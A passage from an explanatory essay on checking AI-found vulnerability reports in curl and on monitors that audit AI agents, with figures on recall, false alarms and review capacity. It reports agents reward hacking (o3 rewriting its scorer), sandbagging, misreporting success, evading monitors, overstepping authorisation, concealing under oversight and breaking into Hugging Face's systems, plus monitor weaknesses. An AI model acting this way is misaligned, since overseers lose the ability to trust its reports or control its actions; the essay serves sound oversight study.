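4. Only then did it call strcpy.

The code did call strcpy, but the report's other claims were false. The text had a fixed length, the supposedly missing check came just before the copy, and the attacker had no control over the value. As with the "clear_logs" task in AuditBench, the conclusion relied on an alarming name instead of evidence of what the code did.

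The report looked better than most first reports. It was in good English and proposed a fix, and its author had a decent reputation on HackerOne, the website where curl receives such reports. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes reading the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the overflow. He then asked where the overflow was, received several invented answers and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a model had written the replies but couldn't be sure. He notes that bad reports were usually quick to recognise and discard before language models.

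In December 2025 the project replaced strcpy throughout its code with a function that checks the size as it copies. The main reason was that later edits can separate a check from the copy it protects. Stenberg's *no strcpy either* (2025) also mentions a minor benefit of removing strcpy, which had been "like a honey pot" for invented vulnerabilities. Stenberg expected no net gain, because models would find something else to report.

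### From false reports to too many true ones

In 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, but the money also attracted people who submitted a model's output without reading it. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

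By April the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as before the AI slop, even though nearly every reporter now used AI. Ending the bounty may have helped, but the project also changed its reporting platform twice in those weeks, and the models had improved. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all ended bounties at the same time, so better models probably explain much of the change.

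Better reports increased the workload, because each real vulnerability needs a patch and an advisory. Two reports a week with 5% confirmed give one real vulnerability every ten weeks, while seven a week with 15% confirmed give about one every week. The number of unconfirmed reports also triples, from about two a week to six. On 14 May the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so they could recover.

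Rejecting every report an AI had helped to write would have spared curl's maintainers much of this, but they would also have turned away a report of one of curl's worst flaws in years. A researcher at Anthropic submitted it on 15 September using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. Under rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a packaged environment in which the maintainers could trigger the flaw themselves, and they confirmed it within hours.

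### When a model is asked to find a flaw

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the same tendency to report non-existent flaws. The internet infrastructure company tested several models on its own code, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it ran on more than 50 repositories. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found that a model told to look for bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not". Most findings were hedged with words such as "possibly" or "in theory". A hedged finding is not overstated, but someone still has to review it, and Cloudflare calls this bias "ruinous" for a triage queue.

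The request itself may be part of the cause. An instruction to find vulnerabilities presupposes that some exist, like the question about "the port scan activity" that led GPT-4o mini to the wrong machine in SIABench. Scale adds to the problem, as it did with AuditBench's chunks, because every search is another chance of a false finding. Cloudflare runs about fifty search agents at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one area.

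Cloudflare also saw more false positives in software written in C and C++. These languages let a program write outside the memory reserved for it, whereas Rust rules out most such errors before the program runs. C code therefore has many more places where a flaw is conceivable, and a model has to follow the surrounding code to check whether a flaw is real. That fits the WebSocket report. But Cloudflare gives no counts, and C programs also contain more real memory flaws, so it isn't clear whether a larger share of the findings in C were false or there were just more findings, both true and false.

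In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's C code. It reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities but listed five other "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the security team spent several hours on the five and confirmed only one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug.

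"Confirmed" here meant that the model had read the source code again. Rereading can catch a missed length check, but it won't help if the model has misunderstood what the program is supposed to do. The May scan's clean result on memory safety also didn't guarantee that the code was free of memory errors. The serious flaw reported in September was a memory error, although it may have been introduced after the scan.

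### Running the suspicion

Reproduction replaces rereading with an experiment, in three steps.

1. **Run the input.** The tester gives the actual program the input that is supposed to cause the failure, using the version named in the report.
2. **Observe the failure.** The tester checks that the program really crashes, writes outside its memory or reveals data it should protect.
3. **Check that an attacker could reach it.** The attacker must be able to supply that input to a program set up as people really use it.

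The second step has to measure what the program actually does. In October 2025 another reporter repeated the claim about strcpy in curl's WebSocket code, this time with a test server as proof. The server reported that the vulnerability had been triggered as soon as curl sent the value that opens any WebSocket connection. It never checked whether curl had written outside the buffer, and the connection went ahead normally.

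A model can pass the first two steps and still describe a flaw that no attacker could use. Suppose a function crashes when it receives a file name longer than 200 characters. A test that calls this function directly will produce a real crash. But if the rest of the program only passes it names from a fixed list, none longer than 12 characters, an outsider can't cause the crash. The function is still worth fixing because a later change might expose it, but the fix isn't urgent.

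Cloudflare therefore gives the two questions to different agents. Its searching agents can compile and run test code. A separate agent, with a different prompt and no ability to report flaws of its own, then tries to disprove each finding. If a confirmed flaw is in a shared library, other agents check whether outside input can reach it in each program that uses the library. Cloudflare considers this last stage the most important. It also recommends using a different model for validation than for discovery, which should make shared errors less likely.

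A crash is good evidence because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the report is. If 5% of reports are genuine, and testers can reproduce 70% of real flaws but mistakenly "reproduce" 1% of false ones, a successful test raises the probability that a report is genuine from 5% to 79%. A failed test lowers it only to 1.6%, because a real flaw may need another operating system or an unusual setting. curl runs on more than 110 operating systems, so a failed attempt on one laptop, like an empty log search, doesn't justify certainty.

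Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, because otherwise the security team has to write one. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of preparing a report, but a model can now often produce one after a prompt or two.

### How many findings survive

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, each with a reproducer. According to Stenberg, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as "just bugs" and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

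| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 415 received by January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| First half of 2025 | 5% | – | – |
| 2026, before the scanner's 45 | about 15% | about 43% | about 42% |
| The scanner's 45, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

(The third row combines the confirmation rate from April with the average share of bugs up to November.)

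The scanner's precision was 91% if any real defect counts as a success, but only 11% if the defect must be a vulnerability, which is lower than the precision of ordinary reports in 2026. The reproducers are a plausible reason for the 91%, though the scanner may also use a better model than other reporters do. They did much less to raise the 11%, because a reproducer shows that a behavior occurs but doesn't show that it matters in practice. Many recent reports to curl, for example, depend on combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use.

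A stricter standard also partly explains the 11%. By November the maintainers had begun to reject minor issues that they would once have accepted as low-severity vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of its 45 findings "low", so it mostly erred in judging which bugs counted as vulnerabilities, not in how severe it made them sound. Human reporters also make this mistake.

These survival rates also cover only finished reports. The scanner may have discarded many weaker candidates before it sent the email, and Cloudflare mentions filtering thousands of raw candidates but doesn't say how many remained.

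### What an incident analyst can borrow

Reproduction can confirm a vulnerability report because a program will do the same thing again under the same conditions, but an incident report is about what somebody did on one occasion. An analyst could copy the script behind "wipe_history", the invented scheduled task, to an isolated machine and watch it delete 40 files. That would establish what the script does, but not who scheduled it or whether they had permission. Similarly, proving that an intruder could have entered the computer wouldn't show that one did.

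Harmless intent is also easier to establish for code than for a security incident. The curl team could dismiss three of the five Mythos findings because the documentation already described the behaviour. Change records can show that activity in an incident was intended, but an administrator who tidies up a server may not record it. Analysts also have less evidence to check than a maintainer with the complete source code, because they see only what the organisation chose to log.

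The time available for testing also differs. curl released the fix for its serious September flaw after 29 days and could keep the details private until then. An analyst who suspects an intruder may have only minutes, and each test gives the intruder longer to act.

Some of the maintainers' habits do transfer to security triage. They have a category for reports that are accurate but have no bearing on security, and they put 36 of the scanner's 45 findings in it. A triage model that can answer only "attack" or "harmless" cannot correctly classify such an observation, for example that an employee broke a password rule. Triage could also separate its questions as Cloudflare does, with one agent establishing whether the script deleted the files and another whether the person who scheduled it was authorised to do so.

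The nearest equivalent to a reproducer is a prediction about evidence that nobody has looked at yet. If an intruder moved from the accounts computer to the file server at 02:02, the server should have recorded a login from that computer at about that time. If it recorded only the backup program's usual login, the intruder explanation is much weaker. If it recorded nothing, the analyst first has to find out whether the server records logins.

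## AI monitors that watch other AI agents

An SOC analyst often has to work out who ran a command. When the suspect is an AI agent, the log usually shows who ran it, and may also include the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted. It is still uncertain whether the user authorised the action and whether a bad result was deliberate.

In trusted monitoring, developers put these questions to the trusted model. They usually choose one less capable than the agent because they tend to have more confidence in older or smaller models. The process has four steps:

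1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, or finishes a whole task.
2. The monitor reads the user's request and the record of the agent's work, and gives a suspicion score.
3. Software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the software blocks the action or adds the case to a queue.
4. People review the most suspicious cases first and stop when they run out of time.

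A monitor can prevent harm by checking each action before it runs, but this slows the agent down. Reading the log afterwards gives the monitor the whole record, though by then it can only limit the damage.

A "trusted" monitor is one that developers don't expect to cover up misconduct. It can still flag harmless work or describe a crashed job as sabotage.

### Auditing finished work

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well models audit the logs of finished tasks. Their main dataset was METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 logs of agents working on software and research problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had people review 2,690 of the logs. The reviewers judged 1,014 harmless and found a behaviour of interest in the other 1,676.

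One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Another is sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs badly. MALT contains 103 logs in which agents hacked a task unprompted. METR found no unprompted sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and then had another model delete references to the instruction from Claude's written reasoning.

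Hall and Thompson used two models METR had already tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to audit the logs. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one log, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that it would always pass, and explained this in its reasoning. Every auditor detected this, which is unsurprising because the log contained both the act and the explanation.

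*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an OpenTools news report on the study, gives GPT-5's recall for reward hacking as 98%, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. MALT has too few reviewed logs to produce these counts, so they must come from the study's second dataset, which covers risky agent behaviour in real use, or from applying the error rates to a larger number of logs.

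The ratio is a precision of 40%, which is higher than that of most of the SOC triage models at realistic base rates. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have this precision if agents misbehaved in about 3.3% of runs. With the same recall, a 2% base rate and a 3% false positive rate would give the same result. The table uses 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and varies the base rate.

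| Share of 100,000 runs with reward hacking | Real catches | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 3.3% | about 3,200 | about 4,800 | 40% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

A company can't use MALT to determine which row applies to its agents. METR found the reward hacking by looking for anomalous scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and it warns against treating the frequencies in the dataset as a base rate. Auditors may also catch a smaller share of the cases that nobody has noticed, because the ones in the dataset had already been found.

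*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides a better estimate of the base rate. Zhang studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents at the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% a severe case of monitor evasion. But here too a model flagged the cases, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, these errors would account for about half of a 2% rate. To limit such errors, the researchers refined their definitions on 100 randomly chosen sessions and had GPT-5.6 Sol sceptically check the severe cases.

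### Failure, cheating and intent

An example from MALT shows how easily an auditor could falsely accuse an agent of sandbagging. The agent gave up on training a model after using half of its token allowance, and wrote that it could not reach the required 90% accuracy. People and other models had completed the task. The log shows that the agent stopped early, but not that it could have succeeded and chose not to. METR itself warns that such behaviour isn't necessarily evidence of sandbagging.

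*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether monitors can distinguish cheating from honest failure. Three models judged saved records of agents that had tried to exploit a task, failed honestly or succeeded honestly. The most capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separated exploits from honest failures better than the weaker ones. It had also completed a clean version of the task in nine of ten attempts, while one small Llama model succeeded in two and another in none. This is a problem for trusted monitoring, because a weaker monitor may not understand why a hard task went wrong. The researchers wanted monitors to flag at most 20% of honest failures, but a monitor that only just met that target would still raise many false alarms wherever agents often fail.

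Long logs make monitoring harder. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines reward hacking data from eleven public datasets. The models it tested had an 82% to 96% chance of scoring a random hack above a random harmless case. The four strongest models were less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets, and the paper concludes that monitoring agents over many steps needs the most work.

An auditor's account can also make an agent look too innocent. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR spent about $400,000 on models to analyse the evidence, and warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often "uncritically" adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Such an account might present a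 break-in as reasonable troubleshooting, which would also be narrative overreach because an agent's description of its purpose doesn't establish its actual purpose.

*How good are slop vestigators* tests models on investigations of this kind. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%. Coverage of the findings makes up 70% of the score, and an overall judgement of the summary the rest. This weighting rewards thorough reports but may do little to discourage models from adding claims that the logs don't support.

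### Why agent work looks like an intrusion

Agents also set off the ordinary detection rules in SOCs. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) analysed 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, which sells automated triage. About 73,000 of the alerts (0.43%) were related to AI tools and agents, and their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer was adding customers during the study, which may explain some of the rise.

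Fishbein classed 94.1% of these alerts as noise, mostly benign triggers of rules written before AI agents existed. Another 5.8% were real security risks but not attacks, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. The confirmed attacks came from outside, such as phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, and none came from a customer's own agent. These figures come from a vendor's own classification, and a high share of noise helps to sell automated triage.

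A coding agent can look like an intruder because it starts command shells, reads stored credentials, downloads software and opens network connections under its user's account. Someone who had taken over the account would do many of the same things. In one of Fishbein's cases, OpenAI's coding agent Codex set off an alert for a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control a machine. Its script had looked for a free port on the developer's own machine and then started a Python program from the developer's project. The installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app set off ransomware alerts.

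Severity ratings didn't help. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts, and the cause was a coding agent setting up a shell environment.

Agents also weaken one of the quickest checks, asking the account's owner whether they did something. Before agents, activity that a user didn't recognise often meant an intruder had taken over the machine. Now an employee can truthfully deny running a command that their agent ran. Fishbein recommends first establishing whether a person or an agent acted, and running agents in isolated environments, where their activity is easier to distinguish from the user's.

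An agent with legitimate intent can still take unsafe actions. To get a single access token, one agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file. Nobody was attacking, but any program that could read the file could have stolen the passwords.

Intezer's platform automatically closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, escalated 5.4% to a person, and marked the rest for follow-up. Since 94.1% of the alerts were noise, at least 12.4% were noise that the platform left open. Noise therefore made up at least two thirds of the open alerts.

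### Auto mode's two stages

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a monitor in everyday use. By default, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, and they approved 93% of the requests. Auto mode passes these decisions to a classifier that runs separately on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This resembles trusted monitoring, except that the monitor doesn't have to be a weaker model than the agent.

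Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the classifier. For other actions, the model first answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it gets the same material again in a second stage and reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft attempts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
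| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false flags and keeps about 89% of the correct flags on "overeager" actions, where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. A correct flag is therefore about 19 times as likely to survive as a false one, compared with 3.6 times in AIDA's review. This difference is surprising because the second stage uses the same model and input as the first. It is probably because the first stage is deliberately crude, so the model rejects many of the false flags once it reasons about them. The two rates come from different sets of actions, so 19 is only a rough figure.

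The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses among 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. As with "wipe_history", the difficulty was judging whether the action was authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the history of the shared code.

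The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the output of the commands, and it removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decisions. Including both made the classifier worse on the overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

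By contrast, METR found that access to the agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging, though it made little difference for reward hacking. An agent that deliberately gives a weak answer may leave no sign of this outside its reasoning, whereas one that deletes a database leaves a command for the monitor to judge.

Errors accumulate over a session as they do over AuditBench's chunks. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 25 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block if errors are independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure, depending on how many actions were checked in each session.

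A false block usually disrupts little. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same 0.4% false-block rate would be much more disruptive if every block ended the session.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which habit, fatigue or automation bias could explain. The study probably overstates auto mode's advantage, because the testers were working in an environment set up for the study and had no data of their own to lose. Still, human approval is much less reliable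 than a policy of "a person approves everything" implies.

### Two hundred reviews for 100,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its staff have time to review 200. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag eight of the harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones.

Staff will review only 200 of the 1,008 flagged actions, 8 of which are harmful. If they choose the 200 at random, they will find an average of 8 × 200 / 1,008, or about 1.6 harmful actions. The other 6.4, on average, will go unreviewed even though the monitor flagged them.

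Adding a second stage with roughly the same error rates as auto mode's second stage would remove 95% of the false flags and keep 90% of the true ones, leaving about 50 false flags and 7.2 true ones. The staff could review all 57 and find about seven harmful actions, with capacity for 143 more reviews.

| Procedure | Flags | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions found in 200 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
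| Random review without a monitor | – | – | 0.02 |
| One stage | 1,008 | 8 | 1.6 |
| One stage with perfect recall | 1,010 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Second stage that removes 95% of false flags | 57 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Second stage that removes 20% of false flags | 808 | 7.8 | 1.9 |

In the last row, the check keeps 97% of the true flags but mostly repeats the first stage's errors, so it helps very little. This is why the check's errors need to be independent of the first model's. The third row shows that even perfect recall would barely help a team that can't review its whole queue.

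A single stage with a stricter threshold could do as well as the good second stage if it had about 72% recall at a false positive rate of 0.19%. At those rates, its flags would just fill the 200 reviews. METR's 80–90% recall is for a false positive rate of 5%, about 26 times as high. METR concludes that monitors are useful if people can review some false positives, but need significant improvement where only very few are acceptable.

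### Calibration and ranking

Developers who test monitors only on attacks can easily choose a bad one. In *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, Kucukkurt and Elasky tested six monitors on 550 attack runs and 550 harmless ones. The last column of the table applies the monitors' error rates, assuming that 1% of runs are attacks.

| Monitor | Attack runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
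| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna looks best on the attacks, but it flagged 13 times as many harmless runs as Kimi K3. A company should therefore set its threshold using its own agents' ordinary work, including failures and clumsy workarounds, and would need to do so again as the work changes. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a rule that flags an agent once enough suspicion has accumulated. The rule contributed eight detections and one false alarm on one set of tasks, but two detections and five false alarms on another.

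Harmless cases matter in training too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. Their first versions rewarded an auditor for concerning findings, or for identifying a behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to present conclusions they hadn't established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and mixed in models without planted behaviour. They found that this mix was necessary to keep false positives low. In the best version, half of the training served this purpose.

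Scores let reviewers rank flagged actions, as SOCs can rank alerts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has its monitors rate severity from 1 to 10 instead of calling an action safe or dangerous. Severity alone can mislead here too. Deleting a production database is severe, but it doesn't belong at the top of the queue if the user explicitly asked for it.

Teams can also use ranking to decide where to spend money on better models. Apollo Research recommends a panel of three judges from different companies, which costs 89 cents per grade. Grading all 100,000 actions in the example would cost $89,000 a day, while grading only the 1,008 flagged ones would cost about $900. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* describes a similar method, which runs a full audit only at suspicious moments. In two small simulations, the method found the same attacks as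 auditing everything, raised no false alarms on harmless runs and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens.

### Evidence for flags and checks on the rest

A reviewer can check an accusation faster if the monitor cites the commands behind it and keeps them separate from any claim about motive. In one of Zhang's cases, a coding agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. A monitor can show that this statement was wrong by citing it alongside the deletion. To call it a lie, the monitor would need further evidence, such as the agent's reasoning, where in this case the agent had acknowledged removing the test.

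Monitors sometimes give no verdict. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to classify the logs in Hall and Thompson's study. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, the model provider's safety filter rejected 16 of 1,215 requests when the system audited everything, and 15 of 347 when it audited only suspicious moments. The nearly equal counts suggest that most refusals concerned the suspicious material. A refusal should therefore put a case in the review queue. Treating it as clearance would repeat the mistake ALERT-BENCH's agents made with empty searches.

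The staff in the worked example could spend their 143 spare reviews on actions the monitor didn't flag. They would find common types of failure that the monitor overlooks, but would learn little about rare ones. If all 143 actions were harmless, the staff could be 95% confident only that less than about 2% of the unreviewed actions were harmful, which could still mean up to about 2,000 harmful actions a day. They could measure the miss rate with far fewer reviews by planting known harmful actions, as Anthropic did in its tester study, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

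### Differences between agents and intruders

Intruders adapt to defences too, but an AI agent may learn from its training or from published descriptions what its monitors look for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had many of the answers they needed for their test. They kept attacking because a public description of the benchmark led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, conclude that the prospect of oversight changed the agents' behaviour, largely by prompting them to conceal what they were doing.

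In their economic model, agents that still commit violations under stronger auditing hide them better. Rare random audits can still deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance which work will be audited. This gives the company another reason to review unflagged actions at random, besides finding the few harmful ones. If agents can erase the evidence, other measures are needed in the model, such as giving an agent credit for stopping.

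Monitors can also improve. Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though these figures cover only these attacks.

Agents come in many identical copies, so their misconduct may repeat. If a monitor with 80% recall judged ten harmful actions independently, its chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million. But if ten copies of one agent did the same thing for the same reason, the monitor might miss all ten or none, and its chance of missing them all could be as high as 20%.

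There are few real examples of AI sabotage to test monitors on. An SOC can draw on decades of recorded break-ins, but METR had to instruct agents to sandbag, and it describes many of the results as obvious. It also notes that no monitor could detect some kinds of sandbagging from a transcript. Recall measured on prompted examples may therefore overstate how well monitors catch an agent that hides its intent without being told to. False positive rates are easier to trust because companies have plenty of harmless agent work to measure them on.

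One missed act of sabotage could do far more harm than thousands of needless reviews, for example if an agent weakened its successor's safety training. This justifies reviewing actions that are less likely to be harmful, but reviewers' time is still limited. In the worked example, the second stage discards an average of 0.8 harmful actions a day, along with about 950 harmless ones. Using the 143 spare reviews on these discarded flags would find about 0.12 harmful actions a day, roughly 40 times as many as using them on actions the monitor never flagged.

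When a blocked agent only has to try again, a company can avoid most of this trade-off by using the cautious first stage alone for its most dangerous actions. In auto mode, this would block 8.5% of harmless actions instead of 0.4%, and miss 6.6% of overeager ones instead of 17%. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.
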